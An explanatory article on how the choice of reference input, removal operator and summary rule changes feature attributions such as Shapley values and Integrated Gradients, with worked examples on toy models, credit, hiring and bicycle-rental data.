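# How the choice of counterfactual or removal method changes feature attributions

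## What a feature attribution compares

A feature attribution is a set of numbers that describes how much each part of an input, called a feature, contributed to a machine-learning model's output. In a model that scores loan applications, the features might be income, existing debt and years in the current job. In an image classifier they are pixels or patches of pixels, and in a language model they are words or fragments of words. The output must be a single number, such as the estimated probability of default or the score for one label. For an input x and a model f, this number is the model score, f(x). An attribution for f(x) is a vector with one entry per feature, positive if the feature raised the score and negative if the feature lowered it.

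People use feature attributions because nobody can find the role of income in a large neural network by inspecting its parameters. But the effect of income on a score is undefined until we specify what the income would otherwise have been. Suppose an applicant earns 40,000 a year and the model favours higher incomes. Her income raised her score compared with an income of 20,000 but lowered it compared with one of 80,000.

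Simple models have the same problem. A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results, so the obvious attribution for a feature is its coefficient times its value. As Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, this implicitly compares the feature's value with zero. A person's height in inches, for example, is compared with that of someone zero inches tall. They also describe a model of height, weight and gender. If the modeller codes male as 0 and female as 1, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0. If the modeller swaps the codes and adjusts the model so that every prediction stays the same, his gender gets −10, because zero now means female.

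The factual input, x, is the input whose score someone wants to explain. A counterfactual input, x', is the alternative it is compared with. A reference, which many papers call a baseline, is a counterfactual input chosen in advance as the standard of comparison. A hybrid input takes some features from x and the rest from x'.

### Three choices inside every method

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so "removing" a feature such as income usually means replacing its value with another. The rule for doing this is called a removal operator. It takes the factual input and a set of features to remove, and returns one or more altered inputs. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 existing explanation methods work by removing features in some way, and that three choices are enough to specify each method.

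One choice is how to remove features. A method can replace them with zeros, with a default such as grey pixels, or with values drawn from a dataset, or it can use separate models trained without them. Covert and colleagues add the requirement that the result must not depend on the removed values. Some popular removal operators fail this requirement. Blurring, for example, removes a feature only in part, since a blurred photograph of a mountain still shows a mountain.

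Another choice is which model behaviour to measure. This is usually the score for one input, but it can also be the loss (how far the model's output is from the correct answer), for one input or averaged over a dataset.

The last choice is how to summarise the measurements into one number per feature. Occlusion, an early method for images, covers one patch at a time and records how far the score drops. RISE, another image method, masks many random sets of pixels and gives each pixel the average score over the masked images where it stays visible. Both methods replace removed pixels with zeros and measure the prediction, so they differ only in how they summarise the results.

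The choices are independent, so a method's name can mislead. IME, QII, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP all explain a prediction and summarise with the Shapley value, but they differ in how they remove features, which users seldom see.

Covert and colleagues leave out methods that do not remove anything, such as those that use only the model's gradient at x. Some gradient methods still need a reference. For example, Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a line from the reference to the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey both removal and gradient methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

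### The value function and the Shapley value

For a given operator and behaviour to measure, the value function v(S) is the model score when the operator keeps only the features in the set S. With a single reference x', v(S) is easy to compute because it is the score of one hybrid input, which takes the features in S from x and the rest from x'. The value v(S) equals f(x) when S contains every feature and f(x') when S is empty.

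A model with d features has 2^d such sets. With 20 features, that gives more than a million numbers to summarize. The most common summary in Covert and colleagues' collection is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. What one employee adds depends on who is already there. So imagine the staff arriving one by one, in every possible order, and note each time how the profit changes when this employee walks in. The average of those changes is the employee's Shapley value. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For features, the formula is

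$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

D is the set of all d features, and the sum runs over every subset S of D that does not contain feature i. The bracket is the change in the value function from adding i to S. The fraction is the share of the d! orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

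Shapley proved that only this formula has all four of the following properties. The values add up to v(D) minus v of the empty set. Features with identical effects on v get equal values. A feature that never changes v gets zero. The values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game. These guarantees explain much of the method's appeal, but they concern v, which someone first has to build from the model, and the theorem doesn't specify how. Chen and colleagues therefore warn against confusing a property relative to v with a property relative to the model.

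### One input and three references

For example, a model that multiplies its two features, f(a, b) = a × b, gives the input x = (4, 3) a score of 12. There are only two orders, a first or b first, so each Shapley value is the average of two changes in the score.

Let the reference be (5, 1), which scores 5. Switching a from 5 to 4 first gives the hybrid input (4, 1) and lowers the score from 5 to 4, a change of −1. Switching a after b starts from (5, 3) and lowers the score from 15 to 12, a change of −3. The average change for a is −2. For b, the changes are +10 (from 5 to 15) and +8 (from 4 to 12), which average 9. The two averages add up to 7, the difference between the input's score of 12 and the reference's score of 5.

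The table below repeats the calculation for two other references.

| Reference | v, nothing kept | v, only a kept | v, only b kept | v, both kept | Shapley value of a | Shapley value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| (2, 3) | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| (5, 1) | 5 | 4 | 15 | 12 | −2 | 9 |

The model and the input never change, yet the attribution to a goes from 6 to −2 and the attribution to b takes three different values. Every number is exact, so estimation error doesn't explain the differences. The Shapley value of a is (a − a')(b + b')/2, where (a', b') is the reference. As long as b and b' are positive, its sign depends only on whether a' is below or above 4. The attribution to b is 0 against (2, 3) because x and the reference have the same b.

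Feature a scores 6 against both (0, 0) and (2, 3), but that is half of a gap of 12 in the first case and the whole of a gap of 6 in the second. Someone who saw only the scores for a would think the two explanations agree.

The other two choices in the framework also change the attributions. With the reference (0, 0), removing one feature at a time and recording the drop in the score gives a and b 12 each, which adds up to twice the score. Adding one feature at a time to the empty case gives them 0 each. The second choice is what to measure, which could be accuracy rather than the score. With the Shapley value and the reference (5, 1), if the correct answer is 10 and v(S) is minus the squared error, a gets +5 and b gets +16. So a lowered the score but made it more accurate, because without a's actual value the model would have overshot by more.

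### How far the choice matters in practice

The choice of removal method can matter less on real data than in a toy model. Covert and colleagues tested this on census data, with a model that uses 12 features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They combined six removal methods with five ways of summarizing the effects, which gave 30 explanation methods, and measured how much the explanations differed for 256 people. Two removal methods gave explanations unlike the rest: replacing a feature with a fixed default (the mean or the most common value) and replacing it with values drawn uniformly from its whole range. The other four gave fairly similar explanations, and two of them were almost indistinguishable. Covert and colleagues suspect that the features in this dataset depend only weakly on one another, or that the model doesn't pick up the dependence. Changing the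 removal method therefore doesn't always change the explanations much, but it would be risky to assume this for a new dataset without checking.

Methods can give different attributions when features are strongly linked. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, imagine a moving company whose model recommends every man and no woman. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who do not, and 10% are women who do not. A man who lifts well gets the top score of 1. SHAP, in its original definition, attributes 0.05 to his being male and 0.05 to his lifting, although the model ignores lifting. KernelSHAP attributes 0.10 to his being male and 0 to his lifting, while IME attributes 0.50 and 0.

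All three are exact Shapley values. The original SHAP gives lifting the odd value of 0.05 because it fills in a missing sex from applicants with the same lifting ability, and every good lifter in the data is a man. The totals differ because the methods start from different average scores. The average among the applicants in the data is 0.9, which leaves only 0.1 to explain. IME weights all four combinations of sex and lifting equally, so it starts from an average of 0.5.

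An auditor who saw only the first pair of numbers would conclude that the model gives sex and strength equal weight, although it discriminates by sex alone. The original SHAP can still be useful to auditors because, as Chen and colleagues note, credit that spreads across linked features can help reveal a model that relies on a protected trait through a stand-in. An engineer debugging the model needs the other kind of operator to find out which inputs the model uses. The sign of an attribution may matter most to a person who contests a decision. Chen and colleagues mention the notices that US lenders must give rejected applicants under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In the multiplication example, "a counted in your favour" and "a counted against you" are both correct, but relative to different references.

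Sarpong and Commey conclude that when two methods disagree and their underlying choices differ, the disagreement reflects the choices and not the model. That seems slightly too strong. The attributions of 6 against the reference (2, 3) and −2 against the reference (5, 1) are both facts about f, and together they fit a score that rises with a on either side of 4. But they are informative only to someone who knows both references.

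### The order of the work

All this suggests settling the comparison first, by choosing the input, the output number and the alternative to compare against. Merrick and Taly's procedure, "formulate, approximate, explain", also begins by formulating the question. Keeping the software's default also means choosing an alternative. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods in high-stakes settings, observes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that switching between zero, mean and median can fundamentally change the attribution.

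The next step is to choose a removal operator. It should suit the comparison and not rely too heavily on out-of-distribution inputs, which are so unlike the training data that the model's output on them may reveal little about its normal behaviour. The scores can then be computed exactly for a handful of features, or estimated by sampling random feature orders when there are more.

A test of a feature attribution also needs its own removal rule. A common test deletes features in order of their scores and measures how fast the output falls. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods on such tests is highly sensitive to what replaces the deleted features.

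The last step is to report the comparison together with the scores. The reason, according to the guidelines in *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to models of physical systems, is that using a different baseline answers a different question and can produce an uncorrelated map. Sarpong and Commey's checklist for such reports has ten items, including the model and the output number, what counts as a feature, the reference, and the rule for filling in absent features.

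## Explaining the difference between two given inputs

A pair-specified explanation takes a stated factual input x and counterfactual input x', and divides f(x) − f(x') among the features that differ. For example, if a lender's model gives one applicant a score of 12 and another a score of 2, the explanation divides the 10-point gap among the features on which the two applicants differ. Nobody has to decide how to represent a "missing" income, because x' supplies the other value.

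### Why this rather than that?

Philosophers studied such comparisons long before people used them to explain neural networks. In *Making a Difference*, Peter Lipton writes that many why-questions have the form "why this rather than that?", and that the right answer depends on the "that". A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why India has a famine when another country with the same drought has none. A failure to store food might explain the difference between the two countries.

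Lipton proposes that explaining a contrast requires a cause that is present in one case and has no counterpart in the other. Suppose Smith has paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains the difference if Jones never had syphilis, but not if both men had it, even though it caused Smith's paresis either way. Lipton adds that we would usually rather compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy, but we can't observe that world, so we use someone similar, such as Jones. He leaves open what to do when the two cases differ in several ways, as they nearly always do.

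Both problems are easier with a model, because anyone who can run f can score an applicant with Smith's income and Jones's debts. Attribution for a pair of inputs is in effect a proposal for the case Lipton left open, although it concerns the causes of the model's output rather than of paresis.

Tim Miller brought this literature to AI researchers with his survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which calls the alternative case the "foil". A foil can be an output or an input. "Why did the model label this photo a husky rather than a wolf?" contrasts two outputs for one photo, while "Why did it label this photo a husky and that one a wolf?" contrasts two photos. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) similarly distinguishes contrasts with a hypothetical alternative from contrasts between two actual cases.

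Choosing a contrast output (here, "wolf") changes the number to be explained from the husky score to the husky score minus the wolf score. If thick fur adds 2 points to each score, it adds nothing to their difference. But those 2 points are still measured against a photo that lacks thick fur, so choosing "wolf" does not supply x'. The same holds for two candidate next words in a language model. As *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes, people often conflate the two kinds of contrast, and the distinction blurs when there are only two possible outputs. For example, if the probability of default is p, the probability of repayment is 1 − p and their difference is 2p − 1, so explaining the difference doubles every attribution.

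### The pair does not fix the scores

In the earlier model f(a, b) = a × b, moving from x' = (2, 1) to x = (4, 3) raises the score from 2 to 12. Three reasonable rules each divide this 10-point increase differently between a and b. The two hybrid inputs are (4, 1), which scores 4, and (2, 3), which scores 6.

| Rule | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from x and change one feature back | 6 | 8 | 14 |
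| Start from x' and add one feature of x | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Baseline Shapley | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The rules differ in how they assign 4 of the 10 points. Raising only a adds 2 points, raising only b adds 4, and the remaining 4 appear only when both change. Changing features back from x credits all 4 to each feature, adding features to x' credits them to neither, and Baseline Shapley splits them equally.

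None of these numbers is wrong. The 6 is how far the score would fall if only a went back to its old value. But numbers meant to divide the difference in score among the features have to add up to that difference, and of the three rules, only Baseline Shapley gives numbers that do so here.

The name comes from Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Baseline Shapley puts the score of a hybrid input into the Shapley formula given earlier:

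$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{D \setminus S})$$

Features with the same value in both inputs drop out of the calculation, which can save many model runs. If two applicants differ on 5 of 20 features, the formula needs 32 runs instead of about a million.

Stating both inputs removes the doubt about the endpoints, but the hybrids between them can still be strange, even when both endpoints are ordinary. Suppose one applicant is 24 and has held her job for a year, and the other is 60 and has held his for 35 years. One of the hybrids is 24 and has held her job for 35 years. The model's score for this hybrid still enters the average.

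### Corners or a straight line

Integrated Gradients divides the same difference without using hybrids. It moves along the straight line from x' to x, changing all features together, and credits each feature with the part of the rise that its own change produces:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For a × b between (2, 1) and (4, 3), Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley both attribute 4 to a and 6 to b. They differ on f(a, b) = a²b, with x' = (0, 0) and x = (1, 1). The function is 0 at both hybrid inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), so whichever feature changes last gets the full increase of 1, and Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1/2. It would do the same for a¹⁰b, which is also 0 at both hybrids. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from x' to x, where a and b both equal α. The gradient is 2α² for a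 and α² for b, and integrating from 0 to 1 gives 2/3 and 1/3.

Sundararajan and Najmi explain how Shapley values relate to Integrated Gradients. They divide each feature's change into many small steps, treat every step as a separate player, and compute the Shapley value over random orders of all the steps. As the steps shrink, a typical order follows the straight line between the two inputs more closely, and for a smooth model the resulting attributions approach Integrated Gradients.

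They also prove a uniqueness result. Unlike Shapley, who stated his properties for v, Sundararajan and Najmi state theirs for f itself. They show that, with some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that has six of them. Four are Shapley's own, carried over to f: the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x') (efficiency), a weighted sum of models gets the same weighted sum of attributions (linearity), a feature that never affects f gets zero (dummy), and two features that f treats interchangeably get equal attributions if their values match in x and also in x' (symmetry). The other two are new:

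- **Affine scale invariance:** a change of units or of zero point, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, changes nothing.
- **Demand monotonicity:** if f never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature in x never lowers its attribution.

Their statement for models leaves out efficiency, but the underlying theorem includes it. The theorem needs efficiency because a method that gave every feature zero would satisfy the other five conditions. The theorem comes from the economics of cost sharing, where f is the cost of a service and the features are how much each customer demands. Demand monotonicity there means that no customer can pay less by demanding more.

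Affine scale invariance also solves the problem with the height model, where swapping the codes for male and female changed a man's attribution. When x' is stated, the new codes apply to both inputs, so the attribution does not change.

Integrated Gradients has a uniqueness result too. It swaps demand monotonicity for proportionality: if f depends only on the sum of the features and x' is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the feature values. For (a + b)³ between (0, 0) and (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, which is 5 to 1. Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Proportionality looks attractive here, and Sundararajan and Najmi call the first result "a bit more principled". They are less sure about the smaller of two numbers, min(a, b), for the same pair of inputs. Integrated Gradients credits the whole rise of 1 to b, the smaller number throughout. Baseline Shapley gives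 each feature 1/2, because both hybrids score 0. (The paper prints 2.5 and −1.5, which does not follow from its own formula.)

So whether a method gives "the unique fair division" depends on which list of axioms is used, and there are two good lists. In practice, the choice between methods often depends on the kind of model. Integrated Gradients needs a gradient, which rules out the tree ensembles common in credit scoring. For images, it has the advantage of blending the two pictures, whereas Baseline Shapley would combine parts of one with parts of the other.

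### What a zero means

If a feature has the same value in x and x', both methods give it zero, because something the two cases share can't account for their difference. The model may still use the feature. In the earlier comparison of (4, 3) with (2, 3), a got 6 points and b got none, but b still affected the size of a's score, which would have been 60 if b had been 30 in both inputs.

Sundararajan and Najmi apply this to a rejected loan applicant, who can get a high school diploma but can't become younger. If x' matches her on age and everything else she can't change, all the attribution will go to features she can change. That helps her, but it doesn't help someone auditing the model for age discrimination, because age gets zero attribution however heavily the model relies on it. Similarly, comparing two men can't reveal that the moving company's model rejects all women.

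A feature that differs between the two inputs can also get zero attribution, either because the model ignores it or because its effects cancel. For example, let f(a, b) be 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise, and compare (0, 0) with (1, 1). Changing a first raises the score by 1, and changing it after b lowers the score by 1. Baseline Shapley averages these effects, so it assigns 0 to a, and likewise to b. Both inputs score 0, so there is no difference to divide between the features, even though changing either one alone would change the output.

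### Where the second input comes from

An actual case, such as an applicant whom the lender approved, is certain to be realistic. But it will usually differ from x in many ways, and the explanation will cover all of them, including some that are irrelevant to what the person described by x cares about. A real case, like Lipton's Jones, is a better stand-in the more closely it resembles x.

The smallest edit that changes the decision produces an input x' that is closer to x by design. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers describes the goal as an input very similar to x whose output is not similar. If a language model samples its outputs, a dissimilar output must be likely enough. A minimal edit usually lands just past the decision threshold, so f(x) − f(x') measures roughly how far the applicant was from approval, not how she compares with a typical borrower.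 If only the complete edit changes the decision, undoing any single change restores the original decision, so each change is necessary however small its share of the difference. The list of changes may then be more informative than the scores.

An edit of this kind explains the model but may be poor advice. *From What Ifs to Insights* (Shmueli, Martens and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a job applicant who would have got an interview if her résumé had included Python and AI. The prediction rests on correlations in the training data, which may not match causes in the world. In deep networks, the smallest edit may also be an adversarial example, a change that flips the output without changing anything meaningful to a person. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) discusses why counterfactual explanations produce such examples.

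A generative model can supply an x' that is close and realistic. In *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021) used a cycle-GAN, a network that learns to translate images of one class into another. They trained one for each pair of classes and kept a translated image only if the classifier gave the new class a score of at least 0.8. They then ran standard attribution methods with the translated image as the reference. To test an attribution map, they copied its highest-scoring pixels from the real image into the translated one and measured how far the classifier's output moved back towards the original class. The resulting DAC score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a few pixels are enough to restore the original classification.

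One dataset consisted of electron microscope images of fruit fly synapses, labelled by the neurotransmitter each synapse releases. A network can tell the classes apart, but human experts cannot. DeepLift, which compares a network's activity for an input and a reference, scored 0.43 in its ordinary form, barely better than the 0.41 for random maps. It scored 0.79 with the translated image as its reference. The same change raised the score of Integrated Gradients from 0.56 to 0.75. On an artificial dataset where the classifier had to tell which of three shapes was missing, Integrated Gradients improved from 0.48 to 0.91. A missing shape is hard to highlight in a single image but easy to see when that image is compared with one that contains the shape.

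The test favours the paired methods because it swaps pixels between the same two images that those methods compare. The ordinary versions typically compare the input with a black image instead. A fairer comparison is with the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two images, which uses no attribution method. On handwritten digits, this difference scored 0.84, as high as the best attribution method. On the synapses it scored only 0.63, so there the attributions added information about which differences matter to the classifier.

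The generator also limits the conclusions, because it may reproduce only some of the differences between two classes, and the maps can't show the rest. Eckstein and colleagues had to discard images whose translation failed, and the number of generators grows with the square of the number of classes. They doubt that the method would work for classes as different as a mouse and a tree.

### One neighbour or a hundred

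For loan applicants, an obvious x' is a similar person whom the model approved. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) tested how many such people to use. Its method, Counterfactual SHAP, finds the K training cases nearest to x for which the model made the opposite decision, and averages the Baseline Shapley values over them. With K = 1, it is a pair-specified explanation. The method also gives each feature a direction, based on whether the neighbours' average is higher or lower than the applicant's value. Scores alone don't show this, because two applicants can have the same score for a feature that one should raise and the other should lower.

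Albini and colleagues trained tree ensembles on two credit datasets (HELOC and Lending Club) and one on wine quality. They then simulated people acting on the explanation. Each person changes only the k features that count most against them, in the suggested direction, until the decision flips, and the size of the change is measured in percentiles. The table compares Counterfactual SHAP with ordinary SHAP that draws on all cases with the opposite decision. Each number is the percentage of people for whom Counterfactual SHAP led to a smaller change, minus the percentage for whom it led to a larger one.

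| Neighbours (K) | HELOC, k = 1 | HELOC, k = 5 | Lending Club, k = 1 | Lending Club, k = 5 | Wine, k = 1 | Wine, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.6 | −31.7 | −28.0 | 8.0 | −0.4 | 8.5 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 5.3 | −14.0 | 21.6 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| 100 | −1.0 | 6.4 | −7.8 | 17.1 | 7.9 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | −0.7 | 3.7 | −1.2 | 7.7 | 0.7 | −37.0 |

Using a single neighbour works badly on HELOC, and on Lending Club when people change only one feature. Albini and colleagues suggest that one point describes too little of the boundary between approval and rejection, while a thousand points are no longer specific to the applicant. They conclude that their method, with K = 100, beats the usual alternatives on all three datasets. But on the two credit datasets, it beats this alternative only if people change at least two features.

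The test is limited because the people are simulated. The rival method also got its directions from overall correlations in the training data, so the table can't separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the directions. The attributions for K = 1 did poorly, but they correctly divided the gap between an applicant and one other person. That doesn't guarantee good advice, which has to work for someone who moves only part of the way towards that person, perhaps in different proportions.

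### Necessary and sufficient features

People who contest a decision often want to know whether a different value for one feature would have changed it. Attributions don't answer this, even when both inputs are specified. In the example with f = a × b, the inputs (2, 1) and (4, 3) scored 2 and 12. The hybrid with only a raised scored 4, and the one with only b raised scored 6. Suppose the model approves every score above some threshold.

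With a threshold of 3, raising either feature is sufficient for approval, so neither is necessary. With a threshold of 10, both are necessary and neither is sufficient. With a threshold of 5, b is necessary and sufficient and a is neither. The Baseline Shapley values are 4 for a and 6 for b at all three thresholds. Explaining the decision itself, coded as 0 or 1, only partly distinguishes these cases. It gives b all the credit at a threshold of 5, but gives each feature 1/2 at both 3 and 10.

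Kommiya Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, measured how much this matters on real data, using 200 test cases from each of three datasets on income and credit. They ranked features with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs for random variations of x. They then used two programs to search for inputs that flip the decision. A feature's necessity is the share of searches that succeed when only that feature may change. Its sufficiency is how much the success rate drops when that feature must stay fixed and all the others may change.

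On German-Credit, which has 20 features, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and it was often below 30%. Searches almost always found a counterfactual when they could change everything except the top three. Sufficiency was close to zero there and on the income data, since fixing a top feature hardly ever prevented the search from finding a counterfactual. The exception was LendingClub, where the lender's loan grade dominates. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%, and when the search needed only one flipped input, changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough. But the grade's sufficiency stayed below 20% with the search program that looks for varied solutions.

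The contrast on German-Credit is less serious than it seems because it compares changing one feature with letting up to 17 change together. Higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity. Letting the top three change together also raised the success rate, though not to 100% when the search had to find several different inputs.

In a hospital model that uses 222 features to predict whether an emergency patient will be admitted, changing the feature that LIME ranked third flipped the prediction almost twice as often as changing the one it ranked first or second. In about a quarter of the cases, that third feature was the severity level assigned by the triage nurse.

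## When no counterfactual input is given

Attribution software will usually run given only a model and a single input x. The calculation still needs something to compare x with, so the removal operator supplies altered inputs. The scores explain how x differs from those inputs, whether or not the user intended that comparison.

Some formulas make an implicit comparison. Input×Gradient, for example, multiplies each feature by the model's gradient at x and has no setting for a reference. But Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that these products approximate the difference between f(x) and the model's output for an all-zero input. Their test case is a neural network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that weather scientists use as a standard example of chaos. In its original units, the system never visits the all-zero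 state. Standardising the inputs, a routine preprocessing step, subtracts their means and makes zero the average state, which changes what the attributions explain.

### A reference distribution as a set of pairs

Marginal replacement fills the removed features with values from a dataset, regardless of which features stay. To compute v(S), the operator takes a row r from the data, combines its values for the removed features with x's values for the kept ones, and scores the hybrid. It then averages over rows:

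$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim R}\bigl[f(x_S;\, r_{D \setminus S})\bigr]$$

R is the reference distribution, which sets the weight of each row. Merrick and Taly show what the Shapley values of this v mean. Each r on its own is a counterfactual input, so the pair of x and r has its own Baseline Shapley values. If v_r is the value function for that pair, then

$$\phi_i(v) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim R}\bigl[\phi_i(v_r)\bigr]$$

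The marginal Shapley values are the average of the pairwise ones because the Shapley formula is linear. It only adds and subtracts values of v with fixed weights, so averaging the scores over the references and then applying the formula gives the same result as applying the formula to each reference and then averaging. Sundararajan and Najmi call this method Random Baseline Shapley. Integrated Gradients has a similar variant, which Sarpong and Commey list as Expected Gradients.

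Suppose the moving company from earlier adopts a stricter model that recommends only men who lift well, and we want to explain one such man's score of 1. We can compare him with four kinds of applicant. The table gives the Baseline Shapley values for each comparison and the weight that each of three methods assigns to it.

| Reference applicant | Score of sex | Score of lifting | KernelSHAP | QII | IME |
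|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, lifts badly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Woman, lifts well | 1 | 0 | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| Man, lifts badly | 0 | 1 | 40% | 45% | 25% |
| Man, lifts well | 0 | 0 | 50% | 45% | 25% |

The weighted averages for sex and lifting are 0.05 and 0.45 for KernelSHAP, 0.075 and 0.475 for QII, and 0.375 each for IME. KernelSHAP attributes nine times as much to lifting as to sex, even though the model treats the two requirements identically, because 90% of the applicants are men and a comparison with another man attributes nothing to sex. QII draws each feature separately, which adds comparisons with women who lift well, although the data contain no such women.

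Averaging the references and computing one attribution is different from computing an attribution for each reference and averaging the results. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) notes that the original DeepSHAP, a method for neural networks, used the average input as its only reference. The two procedures agree for linear models but not in general. For example, take f(a, b) = a × b at x = (4, 3), with references (2, 1) and (6, 5). The average reference is (4, 3), which is x itself, so both attributions are 0. Computed separately, the attributions to a and b are 4 and 6 for the first reference and −8 and −10 for the second, so each feature averages −2. These averages correctly sum to −4, the difference between f(x) = 12 and the average of f over the two references, 16.

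### What the average can hide

If the second reference is (6, 1) instead, the comparison with (2, 1) still gives 4 to a and 6 to b, but the comparison with (6, 1) gives −4 to a and 10 to b. The averages are 0 for a and 8 for b, so a appears irrelevant, even though it raised the score by 4 points in one comparison and lowered it by 4 in the other.

Merrick and Taly found the same thing in a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from the hour, temperature, humidity, season and whether it is a working day. They explained a prediction of 210 rentals for nine o'clock on a May evening, when the average prediction was 151. Temperature got 47 of the 59-rental difference and the hour only 3. Yet the hour had the largest attribution in absolute value in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Presumably its positive and negative attributions mostly cancelled in the average, because nine in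 the evening is busier than the middle of the night but quieter than rush hour.

A larger sample doesn't solve this. With 100 random references, Merrick and Taly's estimate for the hour was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval shrank to between 0.0 and 5.1, but the average being estimated still hides the effect. The interval's half-width is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the pairwise attributions, divided by the square root of the number of references, so it narrows as references are added even if the attributions vary just as much. The first interval implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals.

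The simplest remedy is to report that spread. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the variance and interquartile range before relying on a mean.

Grouping the references tells the user more. Merrick and Taly ran a clustering algorithm on the pairwise attributions, so that references with similar attributions ended up together. These are the five groups for the bicycle model:

| Share of references | Average prediction | Score of hour | Score of temperature |
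|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6% | 28 | 140 | 32 |
| 32.5% | 131 | 31 | 38 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | 107 |
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | 14 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | 58 |

The second and third groups have almost the same average prediction, but the hour's attribution for the evening is positive in one and negative in the other. Grouping the references by prediction would have merged these groups and hidden the difference. However, Merrick and Taly chose the number of groups arbitrarily, and because the algorithm groups attributions rather than hours and temperatures, someone has to inspect the rows to find what each group has in common.

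The third remedy is to choose references that fit the question. If a student wants to know why an essay got a B+, Merrick and Taly would compare it with the essays that got an A−, not with every essay in the pool. For the bicycle model, they mention a cooler hour at two in the afternoon, with similar humidity and season but a much lower prediction. That hour would make a natural single reference.

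In the "formulate, approximate, explain" procedure, the user first formulates a contrastive question, which determines the reference distribution. The user then samples references from that distribution and approximates the Shapley values for each one. Finally, the user summarises the resulting attributions, using a mean only if it represents them well.

Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, formalizes the choice of references. He defines a "relevant subspace" of inputs that have the contrasting output the user has in mind and suitable values for the features the user wants to hold fixed. His example is someone with an average credit score who wants to know why it wasn't higher. If her score equals the average over the data, the usual attributions add up to zero, because there is no difference to explain. Comparing her with people who scored higher gives her an answer. References can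 also be chosen separately for each input, as in Counterfactual SHAP, which uses an applicant's nearest neighbours. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes this method as Random Baseline Shapley with an input-specific reference distribution.

If users leave the choice of references to the software, the explanation can rest on a comparison that nobody would ask for. Merrick and Taly also explained why an income model gave a highly educated person a low chance of earning more than $50,000. When they drew the references uniformly from each feature's whole range, capital gains got an attribution of −0.79 and every other feature was close to zero. The person had no capital gains, but neither did over 90% of the people in the dataset. A uniform draw almost never lands on exactly zero, so nearly every reference had capital gains.

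### Why conditional replacement does not fit

Conditional replacement draws the removed features only from rows that agree with x on the set of kept features, S. This avoids many impossible combinations, but it makes the pool of references depend on S. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the calculation as starting with every row in the data, adding the features of x one at a time, and after each addition deleting the rows that disagree with x on that feature. A row used when no features are kept may be deleted once one feature is kept, so no single counterfactual input works for every subset.

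In general, no choice of references and weights can reproduce the attributions from conditional replacement as an average over pairs. If the model never uses feature i, the dummy property gives i a score of zero in every pair, so any weighted average of those scores is also zero. But conditional replacement can give such a feature a non-zero score.

For example, the moving company's original model ignores lifting, but the original SHAP, which uses conditional replacement, gave lifting 0.05. Lifting adds 0.1 to the average score when it comes before sex in the ordering and nothing when it comes after, and SHAP averages the two.

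Despite the proof, the conditional scores for a particular model can still happen to match a weighted average of pairs. For the stricter model, conditional replacement gives 0.028 to sex and 0.472 to lifting, and weights of 5.6%, 0%, 44.4% and 50% on the four reference applicants in the table give the same scores. But for the original model, those weights give lifting zero, while conditional replacement gives it 0.05. Sundararajan and Najmi also prove that if the features are independent in the data, conditional and marginal replacement give the same scores for any model, so the conditional scores are then averages of pairs.

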